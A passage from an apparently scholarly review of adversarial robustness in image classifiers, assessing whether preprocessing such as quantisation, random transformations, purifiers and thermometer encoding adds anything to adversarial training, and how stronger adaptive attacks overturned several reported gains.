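Melamed and colleagues also give two remedies that add no parameters. Training can start with smaller weights, or it can use L2 regularisation, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. After T steps with step size η and regularisation strength λ, the unused weights are (1 − ηλ)ᵀ times their starting values. With η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and 100,000 steps, that is below 1%. In an experiment on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions, attackers needed larger perturbations in the unused directions when the starting weights were smaller, but this made almost no difference to attacks within the 32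 dimensions the data used.

Irrelevant detail in a photograph is harder to ignore, because the same pixel value often carries both relevant and irrelevant detail. The difference between pixel values of 120 and 123 may mean nothing while the difference between 120 and 200 matters, and no single weight can suppress the first and keep the second. The network has to approximate rounding, which it can do with two ReLU units for each boundary between levels. A convolutional network uses the same weights at every position in the picture, so this takes only a handful of its millions of parameters. A preprocessor that rounds pixel values therefore can't save many parameters directly, but it could still help by providing the rounding from the start, since training might learn it slowly or not at all.

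Stalder and colleagues suggest something similar about their noise and filtering. Large networks with compute-intensive training may learn much the same transformations on their own. In that case, the preprocessor would mainly speed up training, which would save compute more than capacity.

Capacity could matter in another way if a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so that several features share each direction, which researchers call superposition. In the toy models of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), networks became more vulnerable as they stored more features per dimension, because an attacker could alter all the overlapping features at once. Removing features from the input might then reduce the overlap.

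However, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) found that adversarial training in toy models removes non-robust features without a preprocessor. The data contained 70 non-robust features, and the adversarially trained model dropped exactly those 70 in every condition, even where an ordinarily trained model had room for every feature. If large networks behave like this, adversarial training already frees the space that a preprocessor is supposed to free. That would make it hard to explain why wider networks gain more from adversarial training, unless they use the extra capacity to compute the remaining features.

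### The redundancy theorem

Wang and colleagues split a classifier into a part that extracts features Z from the input X and a part that makes a decision from those features. They define the redundancy of the features, for predicting a pattern Y, as

$$R(Z;Y) = H(Z) - H(Z_{\min})$$

H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to record a value. Features are sufficient if they keep all the information the input contains about Y, and Z_min is the sufficient set with the lowest entropy.

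Suppose the three bits of the equality example are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the network keeps all three as features. Then H(Z) is 3 bits. Wang and colleagues take Y to be the pair (x₁, x₂), which needs 2 bits, so the redundancy is 1 bit. If Y is instead the answer, "equal" or "not equal", Z_min needs only 1 bit and the redundancy is 2 bits. A preprocessor can remove one redundant bit by dropping x₃. It can't drop x₁ or x₂ without losing the answer, so to remove the other bit it has to work out whether x₁ and x₂ are equal, which is the classifier's whole task. Redundancy in this sense can be much larger than the amount of detail a filter can safely discard.

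Their theorem is that if a network with sufficient features has adversarial examples, its features are not minimal and so contain redundancy. The proof gives every adversarial input the features of some clean example, which leaves fewer distinct features and so lowers the entropy.

The proof has a gap, because the new features must also be sufficient, and Wang and colleagues assert this without showing it. They let the clean example be any clean image, so an attacked image of a frog could receive the features of a truck, which would destroy information about the label. The gap closes if the clean example is the image the attacker started from and each image has one certain label that the attack does not change. But the theorem then becomes almost trivial. Minimal features would amount to the correct label, and a network that extracted the correct label from every image, attacked or not, would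 have no adversarial examples by definition. Every real network has redundancy by this standard, so the theorem is little help in deciding what to remove.

The theorem also shows only that adversarial examples require redundancy. Redundancy is not sufficient for them, because an equality network can keep x₃ among its features but give it zero weight in the decision. Such a network has redundancy but no adversarial examples.

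Redundancy can protect a network. If a sender transmits a bit three times and the receiver takes the majority, the receiver can recover the bit despite any single error. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (2025) argues that a representation with almost no redundancy offers no other way to recover corrupted information, so a little more redundancy improves robustness. The robust classifier in the earlier example with 10,000 weakly informative values works for the same reason. It needs many values that carry overlapping information and would fail if a preprocessor kept only a few of them.

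### Memorising adversarial examples

The most direct experiment on capacity used MNIST and a network with one hidden layer of 64 units, which has about 50,800 weights. Wang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of weights that would let the network memorise a training set. For each number they tried, they trained that many randomly chosen weights and fixed the rest at zero. They used binary search, trying fewer weights if training accuracy reached the target and more if it didn't. They repeated this for several accuracy targets and attacks, with and without ReLU units. In every case, the network needed fewer weights to memorise clean images than adversarial ones.

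This is good evidence that a fixed set of adversarial examples is harder to memorise, but adversarial training is a different task because the attacks change as the network learns. The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM also learned their examples without becoming robust to PGD. The extra capacity Wang and colleagues measured could differ greatly from the extra capacity needed for robustness.

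A further comparison with images containing random noise of the same size would have shown whether attacks are harder to memorise than other disturbances. Comparing attacked images before and after compression would also have tested whether preprocessing saves capacity. If it does, the network should need fewer weights to memorise the compressed images.

### Measuring the extra information

Wang and colleagues also tested whether attacked images contain more information than clean ones. They estimated the images' entropy and recorded their size in bytes after heavy JPEG compression. Besides FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack, they used DeepFool, which finds a small perturbation by moving an image step by step towards the nearest class boundary.

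| Images | MNIST entropy | MNIST compressed size | CIFAR-10 entropy | CIFAR-10 compressed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.741 | 431 bytes | 9.595 | 741 bytes |
| FGSM | 2.488 | 504 bytes | 9.937 | 872 bytes |
| DeepFool | 4.844 | 510 bytes | 9.675 | 743 bytes |
| Carlini–Wagner | 4.094 | 437 bytes | 9.621 | 742 bytes |

DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner more than double the entropy of MNIST images, because most of each image is uniformly black and even tiny changes create many new pixel values. They raise the entropy of CIFAR-10 images by only 0.8% and 0.3%, respectively. A second estimator gives an entropy of 7.104 for the clean CIFAR-10 images instead of 9.595, so the choice of estimator affects this figure far more than either attack does.

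Wang and colleagues conclude that attacks add irrelevant bits and that entropy could help detect these attacks. The CIFAR-10 figures fit this conclusion poorly, since an attack can evidently fool a network while adding almost no information. Its success depends on the direction in which it moves the pixel values.

Finally, they measured the entropy of the features just before a network's decision. When they retrained networks with different shares of adversarial examples, this entropy fell as accuracy on attacked images rose. This agrees with the toy models in which adversarial training drops features. It also weakens the case for combining the two methods, because a network that has already learned to discard the detail has less to gain from a preprocessor.

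### Whether the detail is really irrelevant

Photographs contain a lot of predictable structure. Melamed and colleagues applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of images varies most. In CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 values, 216 directions account for 95% of the variance. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) starts from the hypothesis that natural images lie near a region of far fewer dimensions and that attacks push them out of it. When a perturbation is roughly at right angles to the images that JPEG can represent well, compression brings the attacked image back toward that region.

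But detail that varies little can still matter for the label. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, give the example of telling birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of them, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird, so telling those apart requires checking for a beak. The presence of a beak varies less than wing length, so a method that keeps only the largest variation could discard it. The paper also cites earlier work in which PCA failed to make networks more robust.

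They attribute this to how slowly ordinary training learns low-variation features. In their theory, a feature with a tenth of the spread takes about a hundred times as many steps to learn. They therefore recommend longer or better training instead of removing dimensions, and report about 60% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without adversarial training. That figure may be too high because they tested only with PGD, and very long training can leave PGD with almost no gradient to follow.

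The most serious challenge to the argument comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They added a small perturbation to each training picture so that an ordinary network assigned it to another, randomly chosen class, and then relabelled the picture with that class. A picture of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". To a person, the resulting training set looks completely mislabelled, yet a new network trained on it classified unmodified test pictures well. Almost the only link between the training pictures and their labels was the perturbation, so the perturbations must contain patterns that help to predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features, and a preprocessor that removes them also removes useful information.

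Ilyas and colleagues also found some support for preprocessing. They rebuilt the training pictures to contain mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network, and ordinary training on these pictures produced some robustness. But when Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment at 8/255 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), robust accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

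Crawford and colleagues argue that both accounts are partly right. Some attacks use predictive features, while others, which they call adversarial bugs, exploit quirks of a single network. To tell them apart, they trained four more networks in the same way from different random starting weights and checked whether the attack affected those too. Against ordinary networks, bugs were common at very small budgets, and attacks that use predictive features became dominant as the budget grew.

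They also applied random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes to images attacked with both methods. This returned 86% of the images to their original class when the attack was designed not to transfer to other networks, but ordinary PGD attacks still produced the attacker's chosen class 95% of the time. The attackers had not prepared for these transformations, so even the 86% is an optimistic estimate of how well preprocessing protects a network.

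This is discouraging for combining preprocessing with adversarial training. Mild preprocessing seems to work best against bugs, and Crawford and colleagues found that adversarial training already protects against those. The attacks that still succeed tend to use predictive features, which a preprocessor can't remove without some loss of accuracy.

This also weakens the advice from Wang and colleagues to quantise the inputs more and more coarsely and stop when accuracy starts to fall, when they expect most of the noise and little of the content to have gone. Panda, Chakraborty and Roy (2019), in *Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, measured how quantisation affects the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 88.9% with all 256 levels, 87.1% with 16, 86.6% with 8 and 82% with 4. Panda and colleagues expect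 longer training to recover some of the loss, but there is no obvious point at which only noise has gone. Nearly black-and-white digits are much easier, since thresholding them loses almost nothing. In any case, the rule is based on accuracy, and rounding that leaves accuracy intact may still leave the network easy to attack.

### Counting the preprocessor's own parameters

Rounding has no trained parameters, but a denoiser can have millions, and these count towards the capacity of the defended model. If a denoiser with 30 million parameters allows a classifier with 6 million to replace one with 36 million, the total is unchanged. The fair comparison for a denoiser and classifier together is therefore a plain network with the same total number of parameters. If the combination is still better, the advantage must come from its design or training.

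The denoiser's computation should be counted too. Every image passes through the denoiser, and if training attacks the whole model, so does every step of every attack. A fixed filter has no parameters but may still take many operations. Sharing a single denoiser among several classifiers can save computation.

Trained denoisers are also vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Wang and colleagues recommend lossy compression partly because an adaptive preprocessor, such as an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it), has adversarial examples of its own. Making the denoiser robust may then require the capacity it was meant to save.

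### Telling freed capacity from a harder attack

A preprocessor can raise measured robustness either by freeing network capacity or by making the attack harder to compute. The two can be hard to tell apart, because both raise robust accuracy under a standard attack and both can raise clean accuracy. In the second case, clean accuracy can rise because training on weakened attacks reduces it less.

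A proper test would adversarially train networks of several widths, with and without the preprocessor, and attack each one with full knowledge of the whole model. It would then find the smallest network that reaches a given robust accuracy, counting the preprocessor's parameters and giving both versions the same training compute. If the preprocessor frees capacity, the gain should survive better attacks and be largest in networks that were too small to fit the adversarial examples they were trained on. If it only obstructs the attack, the gain should shrink as the attack improves, whatever the size of the network. A smaller gain in large networks is not enough to show that the preprocessor frees capacity because, as Stalder and colleagues point out, large networks may be closer to a ceiling.

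Panda and colleagues report results that seem to fit the first pattern. They argue that coarser inputs allow even a low-capacity network to cover the data well. They compared an ordinary network with a lower-capacity binary one, whose weights and activations could only be +1 or −1, and trained neither adversarially. Under FGSM at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, reducing the input from 256 levels to 4 raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 61.1% to 79.1%, and the binary network's by more, from 55.1% to 80%.

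The results at larger budgets suggest a different explanation, that the attack started from rounded pictures. The binary network's accuracy was still 80% at 16/255 but fell to 36.7% at 32/255. With four levels, each level covers 64 pixel values and rounding moves them all to the middle, so a rounded value must move by 32 to reach the next level. One would therefore expect a sudden drop at 32/255 if the attack had started from rounded pictures. A real attacker starts from the original picture, where a pixel value of 62 needs to move by only 2 to reach the next level.

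## The view that preprocessing gains come from weak attacks

Rounding seemed to protect Panda and colleagues' binary network almost completely, probably because the attack started from pictures that were already rounded. Sceptics suspect that most reported gains from preprocessing have an explanation of this kind. They point out that adversarial training already prepares a network for the worst perturbation the trainer can find. A preprocessor T improves on that only if the worst picture within the budget does less harm with T than without it:

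$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(F'(T(x+\delta)),\, y\big) \;<\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(F(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here F is the adversarially trained network on its own, and F′ is the network behind the preprocessor, which may be F itself or a retrained version. To satisfy the inequality, T must remove options the attacker could otherwise use. Gradient masking does not do this, because it only makes adversarial images harder to find. As Athalye and colleagues put it, if two defences are equally robust but one takes ten seconds to attack and the other takes one second, the one that takes longer to attack is not more robust.

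A preprocessor can also help the attacker by amplifying small changes. If T rounds every pixel value to 0 or 255, a value of 125 becomes 0. An attacker with a budget of 8 can raise the original value to 133, which T rounds to 255, so a change of 8 in the image changes the network's input at that pixel by the full 255.

Plain adversarial training provides a baseline for how much a reliable measurement of robust accuracy should fall when attacks improve. AutoAttack lowered the measured robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues by three percentage points, while better attacks lowered it by tens of points for many preprocessing defences.

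### Transformations unknown to the attacker

An early comparison seemed to favour preprocessing. *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested five transformations on ImageNet. JPEG compression and rounding pixel values to eight levels were familiar methods. A third method averaged the network's predictions over 30 random crops. Total variance minimisation kept a random half of the pixels and rebuilt the smoothest picture consistent with them. Image quilting replaced each small patch with a similar one from a database of a million patches taken from clean pictures.

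Guo and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on transformed images and compared three of these defences with ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples computed against several networks. The Euclidean norm of the perturbations was about 6% of the image's norm.

| Attack | Cropping | Total variance minimisation | Quilting | Ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
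| None | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% | 80.3% |
| FGSM | 49.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% | 69.2% |
| Iterative FGSM | 43.9% | 41.0% | 33.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepFool | 44.9% | 44.7% | 34.5% | 1.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 41.1% | 48.4% | 30.5% | 22.2% |

The transformations did much better than the adversarially trained network against every attack except FGSM. But the attacker knew the classifier and not the transformation, so each attack targeted only part of the defended model, while attacks on the adversarially trained network targeted the whole model. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, but note that their defences also had a disadvantage because they used no knowledge of the attacks.

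The adversarially trained network was also a weak baseline. It had trained on FGSM examples, and its accuracy fell from 69.2% to 5.1% under the iterative version, the same failure Kurakin and colleagues had seen with one-step training. A network trained with PGD would have been a fairer comparison. Guo and colleagues left combining their transformations with ensemble adversarial training to future work, so the table could not show whether preprocessing adds anything to it.

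They argued that a strong transformation should be random and impossible to differentiate, and that median filtering is probably weak because an attacker can compute gradients through it. That standard favours transformations that obstruct the attack, whether or not they remove the perturbation. Athalye and colleagues soon got around the obstruction by using EOT against cropping, BPDA against rounding and JPEG, and both against total variance minimisation and quilting. Accuracy fell to 0% even for the strongest defence, with perturbations about a sixth as large as those in the table.

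### Thermometer encoding

Buckman and colleagues (2018) did combine an input transformation with adversarial training, and initially reported a very large gain. Their thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With l levels, entry k is 1 if the value v is greater than k/l:

$$\tau_k(v) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The encoding was meant to stop many small shifts from adding up. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000 because it is above the first six thresholds. An attacker with a budget of 0.031 can raise 0.66 to at most 0.691, which leaves the code unchanged. The same attacker can raise 0.69 to 0.721, which switches on the seventh entry.

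The encoding has no useful gradient, so Buckman and colleagues built an attack, LS-PGA, that works on the encoded values. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, they measured 50% robust accuracy for a network with the encoding but no adversarial training, and 80% after training on seven-step LS-PGA attacks. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% for ordinary adversarial training.

The original tests already showed a sign of gradient masking. Adversarial examples made for an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced the defended network's accuracy to 67%, while LS-PGA, which had full access to the defended network, reduced it only to 80%.

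Athalye and colleagues applied BPDA, with a ramp as the stand-in for each entry:

$$\hat\tau_k(v) = \min\big(\max(v - k/l,\, 0),\, 1\big)$$

For a value of 0.66, the ramp has a slope of 1 for the six entries that are on and 0 for the other four. The gradient for the pixel is then the sum of the network's gradients for those six entries, which gives PGD a direction. (They write that rounding the ramp down recovers the encoding. It has to be rounded up, but the attack only uses the slope, so the slip does no harm.)

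The network's accuracy fell to 0% without adversarial training and from 80% to 30% with it. That 30% is 17 points below the accuracy of a network trained adversarially without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the attack used in training, LS-PGA, which was comparatively weak. They say the network learned to withstand LS-PGA but not stronger attacks.

This explanation leaves open whether the encoding itself is harmful. A network trained on BPDA attacks might have matched or outperformed ordinary adversarial training, but Athalye and colleagues did not report such a test. The result does show that a preprocessor can damage adversarial training by obstructing the attack used in training. Athalye and colleagues also tested PixelDefend, which uses an image generator to move each picture towards a more probable one. Adding it to an adversarially trained network neither helped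 nor hurt.

### Defences that adapt at test time

Some defences run an optimisation for every test picture, adjusting either the picture or the network's internal state before classification. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-evaluated nine of these on CIFAR-10. All nine had lower robust accuracy than their designers reported, and they took 2 to 518 times as long as the underlying network to classify a picture.

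Five of the nine used a network that was already robust:

| Defence | Running time | Reported | Re-evaluated | Same network without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE layer | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| HD | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Anti-adversaries | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| AID-purifier | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Contrastive purification | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |

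Four of the five defenses made the network less robust, and one made no difference. The neural ODE layer changes the network's features, but the other four are preprocessors in the sense used here. Most of these tests used 1,000 pictures, so losses of one or two points could be partly due to chance. HD, for example, lost two points on the network in the table but made almost no difference to two others. The AID-purifier's loss of 5.5 points is harder to attribute to chance, and it lost about as much on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

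The anti-adversary defence is the clearest example of an illusory gain. It adjusts the image to make the network more confident in the class it already predicts. This almost never changes the prediction, so it cannot correct a mistake. But it makes the network extremely confident almost everywhere, which flattens the loss and hinders any attack that relies on confidence scores. When Croce and colleagues used an attack that uses only the predicted label, accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the defence.

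Other gains arose because AutoAttack, by default, returns the original picture when it fails to fool a network. Several teams had run AutoAttack on the plain robust network and then tested the defended one on the results. The plain network withstood most attacks, so most of those pictures were unaltered. Croce and colleagues instead kept the most harmful perturbation found for each picture, even when it had not fooled the plain network.

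A purifier may weaken a robust network because the attacker can influence what the purifier does. HD can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, the same as the attacker's budget. The classifier can therefore receive a picture 16/255 away from the original, twice the distance it trained for. Trained denoisers can have the same problem. Zhou and colleagues found that a denoiser's output under attack could contain more harmful noise than the attacked picture.

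The AID-purifier raised accuracy in one case, from 10.5% to 29.1% on a set of photographed house numbers. But it was making up for poor training. The network was unusually weak, and Croce and colleagues could get more than 40% from standard adversarial training alone.

The other four defences used networks with little or no robustness. Three of them raised robust accuracy by less than six points, and one of those three was tested at a perturbation budget of only 2/255. The fourth, which adds noise and then removes it with a trained network, raised robust accuracy from 0% to 33.7%. That is a real improvement on an undefended network, but it made classification 176 times slower and did worse than adversarial training.

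### Random transformations

A single transformation may be easy to attack, so in 2019 Raff and colleagues proposed Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which applies several randomly chosen transformations to each picture, in random order and at random strengths. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes the options, which include JPEG compression, swirling, zooming, added noise and colour changes. It also describes the original evaluation, which combined EOT with BPDA, the two standard techniques for adaptive attacks. Raff and colleagues reported 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training on ImageNet.

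Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found that the BPDA part of that evaluation was poor. Raff and colleagues had trained a small network to imitate each transformation and used that network's gradient. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and compared different gradients at ε = 16/255. With the imitation networks, the attack left accuracy at 52.3%. Treating every transformation as if it did nothing lowered accuracy to 36.5%. Using exact gradients wherever they existed, and imitation networks only for the rest, lowered it to 25.2%.

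Each output pixel of an imitation network depended only on input pixels less than 11 pixels away. Such a network cannot imitate cropping, which may move a pixel much further across a 224-pixel-wide image. BaRT also applies its transformations in sequence, so one bad gradient can spoil the whole calculation.

Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest version of the defense they could, using only differentiable transformations and tuning each one's strength automatically. They also built a better attack. It reduces noise in the gradient by averaging the network's raw class scores over random draws before computing the loss, and it uses momentum so that each step also depends on earlier ones.

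| Attack | Imagenette, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| PGD with EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| New attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

On Imagenette, AutoAttack barely affected a defence that a better attack almost completely broke. One reason is that AutoAttack usually stops attacking an image after the network's first error. Against a randomised defence, a single error may be luck, so the attacker should continue until the network is wrong on most random draws.

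Finally, they combined the random transformations with adversarial training, using 50 steps of the new attack. The abstract describes a large gain in robustness, but this is relative to the transformations alone. Robust accuracy rose from 29.9% to 41.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 6.3% to 8.7% on Imagenette, while ordinary adversarial training reached 45.3% and 37.1% respectively. Clean accuracy on Imagenette was 88.8%, compared with 78.3% for ordinary adversarial training, as one would expect if the training attacks were too weak to change the network much.

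Here too, the preprocessor made adversarial training harder. The new attack needed more than 1,000 steps before its results levelled off, while ten steps of PGD are enough to train an ordinary network. Running 1,000 steps is practical for attacking one image, but adversarial training has to attack every image in every pass through the data. Sitawarin and colleagues think that training with 1,000-step attacks might produce a robust network, but it required too much computation for them to try. Until someone finds a faster attack, this kind of randomness adds far more computation for the defender than for the attacker.

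### Why randomness loses its effect

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues raised a more general objection in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, also in 2022. They first found that many random defences contained too little randomness to need EOT. An earlier attack on the defence by Guo and colleagues had used 1,000 steps with 30 random draws at each. Gao and colleagues used one draw per step and a smaller step size, and their attack still succeeded on 99.0% of pictures. A long attack with small steps averages over the randomness across its steps.

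Defences with more randomness face a different difficulty. Random transformations reduce clean accuracy, so engineers normally train the network on transformed pictures to recover it. The network learns to give the same answer whichever transformation it receives, a property called invariance. If invariance is perfect, then for every input x and every random draw r,

$$F(T_r(x)) = F(x)$$

and the defended network behaves exactly as if the preprocessor were absent.

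Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional example. The label y is +1 or −1, each input x is y plus standard Gaussian noise, and the best classifier answers with the sign of x. The attacker can shift x by ε. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, which pushes inputs to the right. Retraining moves the boundary from 0 to 1 to compensate. A majority vote over many random draws then cancels the remaining randomness. With ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, their formulas give these figures:

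| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Defence, old boundary | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Defence, new boundary | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Defence, new boundary and majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, where the defence helps at first but the benefit disappears as the classifier becomes invariant. They prove that this always happens in their setting. Most researchers instead report the robust accuracy in the middle column, which the defence never improves. The last column improves only because the noise reduces clean accuracy by a larger proportion than it reduces accuracy under attack.

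Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with real networks on Imagenette. Before retraining, a few BaRT transformations made attacks much less successful. After retraining, clean accuracy was above 90% and attacks succeeded almost every time. Gaussian noise also became less protective after retraining, but the loss was smaller. They concede that random preprocessing can still obstruct an attacker who knows little about it and can try only a few pictures.

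Their main experiments do not include adversarially trained networks, so the evidence about combined defences is indirect. Adversarial training behind a random preprocessor also strongly pushes the network to become invariant to the preprocessor's randomness. If that happens, the randomness could still change what the network learns, as varied training pictures do, but it would no longer protect the network by confusing the attacker. This fits Tramèr and colleagues' observation that randomness rarely helps a defence unless there is a principled reason for it.

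### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A more recent defence reached the top of the usual benchmark before it was re-evaluated. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) starts with a preprocessor that makes four copies of a picture, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide. It adds noise to each copy, shifts it slightly, changes its contrast and colour, and enlarges it back to full size. The network receives all four copies at once. The design loosely imitates human vision, in which the eye constantly moves and sees most of a scene in low resolution.

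The second part of the defence collects predictions from many layers of the network, since an attack that fools the last layer often leaves earlier ones unaffected. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions by subtracting each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracting each class's highest score across the layers, and taking the third-highest resulting score for each class. This prevents one badly fooled layer from determining the prediction.

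Without adversarial training, the best version reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under randomised AutoAttack. Light adversarial training raised these figures to 78% and 51%, compared with the records at the time of 73.7% and 42.7%. The CIFAR-10 result came from 128 test images, so the lead over the record was about six images.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, used the published code to train a version of the defense without adversarial training. They first tested the original attack on a network modified to guarantee an adversarial example near every picture. The attack found one in only 60% of cases, so it was too weak to support a claim of robustness.

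Their own attack used familiar techniques. They replaced CrossMax with a plain average, computed adversarial examples against that easier network, and tested those examples on the real defence.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Plus replacing CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Plus EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Plus more steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

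These figures come from only 100 pictures, but chance cannot explain a fall from 62% to 11%.

The first version of this re-evaluation had a serious mistake. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured each round's budget from the image the previous round produced. Perturbations could therefore reach 160/255, and the reported robustness was close to zero. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error, and they now save the attacked images and check them with a separate program. The table gives the corrected figures.

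Fort measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100, using a stronger version of the defence and properly limited attacks. This is higher than the 14% in the re-evaluation but far below the original 48%. Fort also argues that some successful attacks change what a picture shows. At a lecture, most of the audience chose the same labels as the network, calling an attacked picture of a house a road and one of the sea a mountain. The test used only two pictures and a short list of possible answers, but Bartoldson and colleagues also found many attacked pictures that people could no longer classify correctly.

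Zhang and colleagues could not test the adversarially trained version because neither the models nor the training code was public. Nobody has refuted its 78% result, but it comes from the same test that gave 62% in a case where a stronger attack reduced accuracy to 11%. It is also unclear how much the preprocessor contributes. With adversarial training but without the combination of layers, the network reached only 47% under AutoAttack, and nobody has tested that version with a stronger attack.

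### What the leaderboard leaves out

RobustBench avoids many of these problems by restricting entries. According to Croce and colleagues, it excludes networks with zero input gradients, randomised defences, and defences that run an optimisation for each test image. AutoAttack can seriously overestimate the robustness of all three, so a standard ranking would be unreliable.

These rules exclude many preprocessors that engineers might want to combine with adversarial training. Rounding has a zero gradient almost everywhere, added noise makes a defence random, and many purifiers run an optimisation. A fixed, differentiable filter would be eligible. Because many preprocessors could not enter, their scarcity on the leaderboard is weak evidence that they fail. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions may hold back useful defences. Because of these restrictions, the two figures also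 deserve different degrees of trust when a paper compares a randomised defence with the leading entries, as Fort and Lakshminarayanan did.

### The reply to the sceptics

Zhang and colleagues write that, apart from adversarial training, defences of this kind have all been broken. Combining adversarial training with thermometer encoding, PixelDefend, random transformations or any of the five test-time defences also failed to clearly improve on adversarial training alone on CIFAR-10 under a strong attack.

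But none of these eight failed defences involved a network trained from the start against a strong attack on the whole model, so they do not show what happens in that case. The test-time defences were added to finished networks, which had no chance to adapt to them. Thermometer encoding and random transformations were part of training, but the attacks used there were too weak. Zhou and colleagues reduced the harm done by denoisers by training them on strong attacks on the whole model, though they kept the classifier fixed. The noise and filtering that Stalder and colleagues proposed in 2026 are present throughout adversarial training, so the earlier failures do not show whether that approach works.

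Preprocessors also do not always have to fail. In the earlier example with 10,000 values of +1 or −1, rounding removes any shift of 0.5, so no attack within that budget can change the rounded input. Gao and colleagues allow for this when they suggest looking for defences that affect only adversarial inputs. Rounding is such a defence here, because it leaves every clean input unchanged. Photographs have no such gap between their allowed values, so the example proves that a preprocessor can help but not that one will help on CIFAR-10.

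Some robustness survived the stronger attacks. The random transformations kept 29.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, and the purifier that adds and removes noise kept 33.7%, while ordinary networks had 0%. Preprocessing evidently can remove some of the attacker's options, but it is unclear whether it removes any that adversarial training has not already removed.

Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to break a defence, so a defender has to show that no attack works. Any gain from preprocessing is therefore provisional, but it is much more credible if it survives certain tests. Croce and colleagues recommend attacking the plain network and trying the resulting perturbations on the defended one, including those that failed against the plain network. They also recommend using attacks that need no gradients, and fixing the random draws to see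 how much of the effect comes from randomness. If the preprocessor's advantage over the same network without it disappears in any of these tests, the original attack was too weak.

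## Quantisation: why the result depends on the data

Rounding can undo an attack completely when every pixel value is far from the boundaries between levels, as in the earlier example with 10,000 values of +1 or −1. In a photograph, many values lie close to a boundary, and an attacker only has to push those across. Quantisation is therefore the preprocessor whose effect is easiest to predict, because the distribution of pixel values shows roughly how much rounding can help. Experimental results on adversarially trained networks are mostly consistent with this.

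### What rounding does to a perturbation

If an image has only black (0) and white (1) pixels, rounding each pixel at 0.5 undoes any attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.3, because a black pixel can rise only to 0.3 and a white one can fall only to 0.7.

Now suppose the values are spread evenly from 0 to 255, the preprocessor rounds them to eight levels, and the budget is 8. The levels are about 36 apart, with seven boundaries halfway between them. The attacker can push any value within 8 of a boundary across it, so 112 of the 255 units (7 × 16) are exposed, or about 44% of the values. Each crossing moves the network's input by about 36, more than four times the budget.

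An attacker usually wants to move each value in a particular direction. About 22% of the values can cross a boundary in that direction, and 22% of 36 is 8. The average movement is therefore the same as without rounding. This does not depend on the number of levels. With k levels and ε on the 0-to-1 scale, the share of values that can cross is ε(k−1) as long as the levels are more than ε apart, and each crossing moves the input by 1/(k−1):

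$$\varepsilon\,(k-1) \times \frac{1}{k-1} = \varepsilon$$

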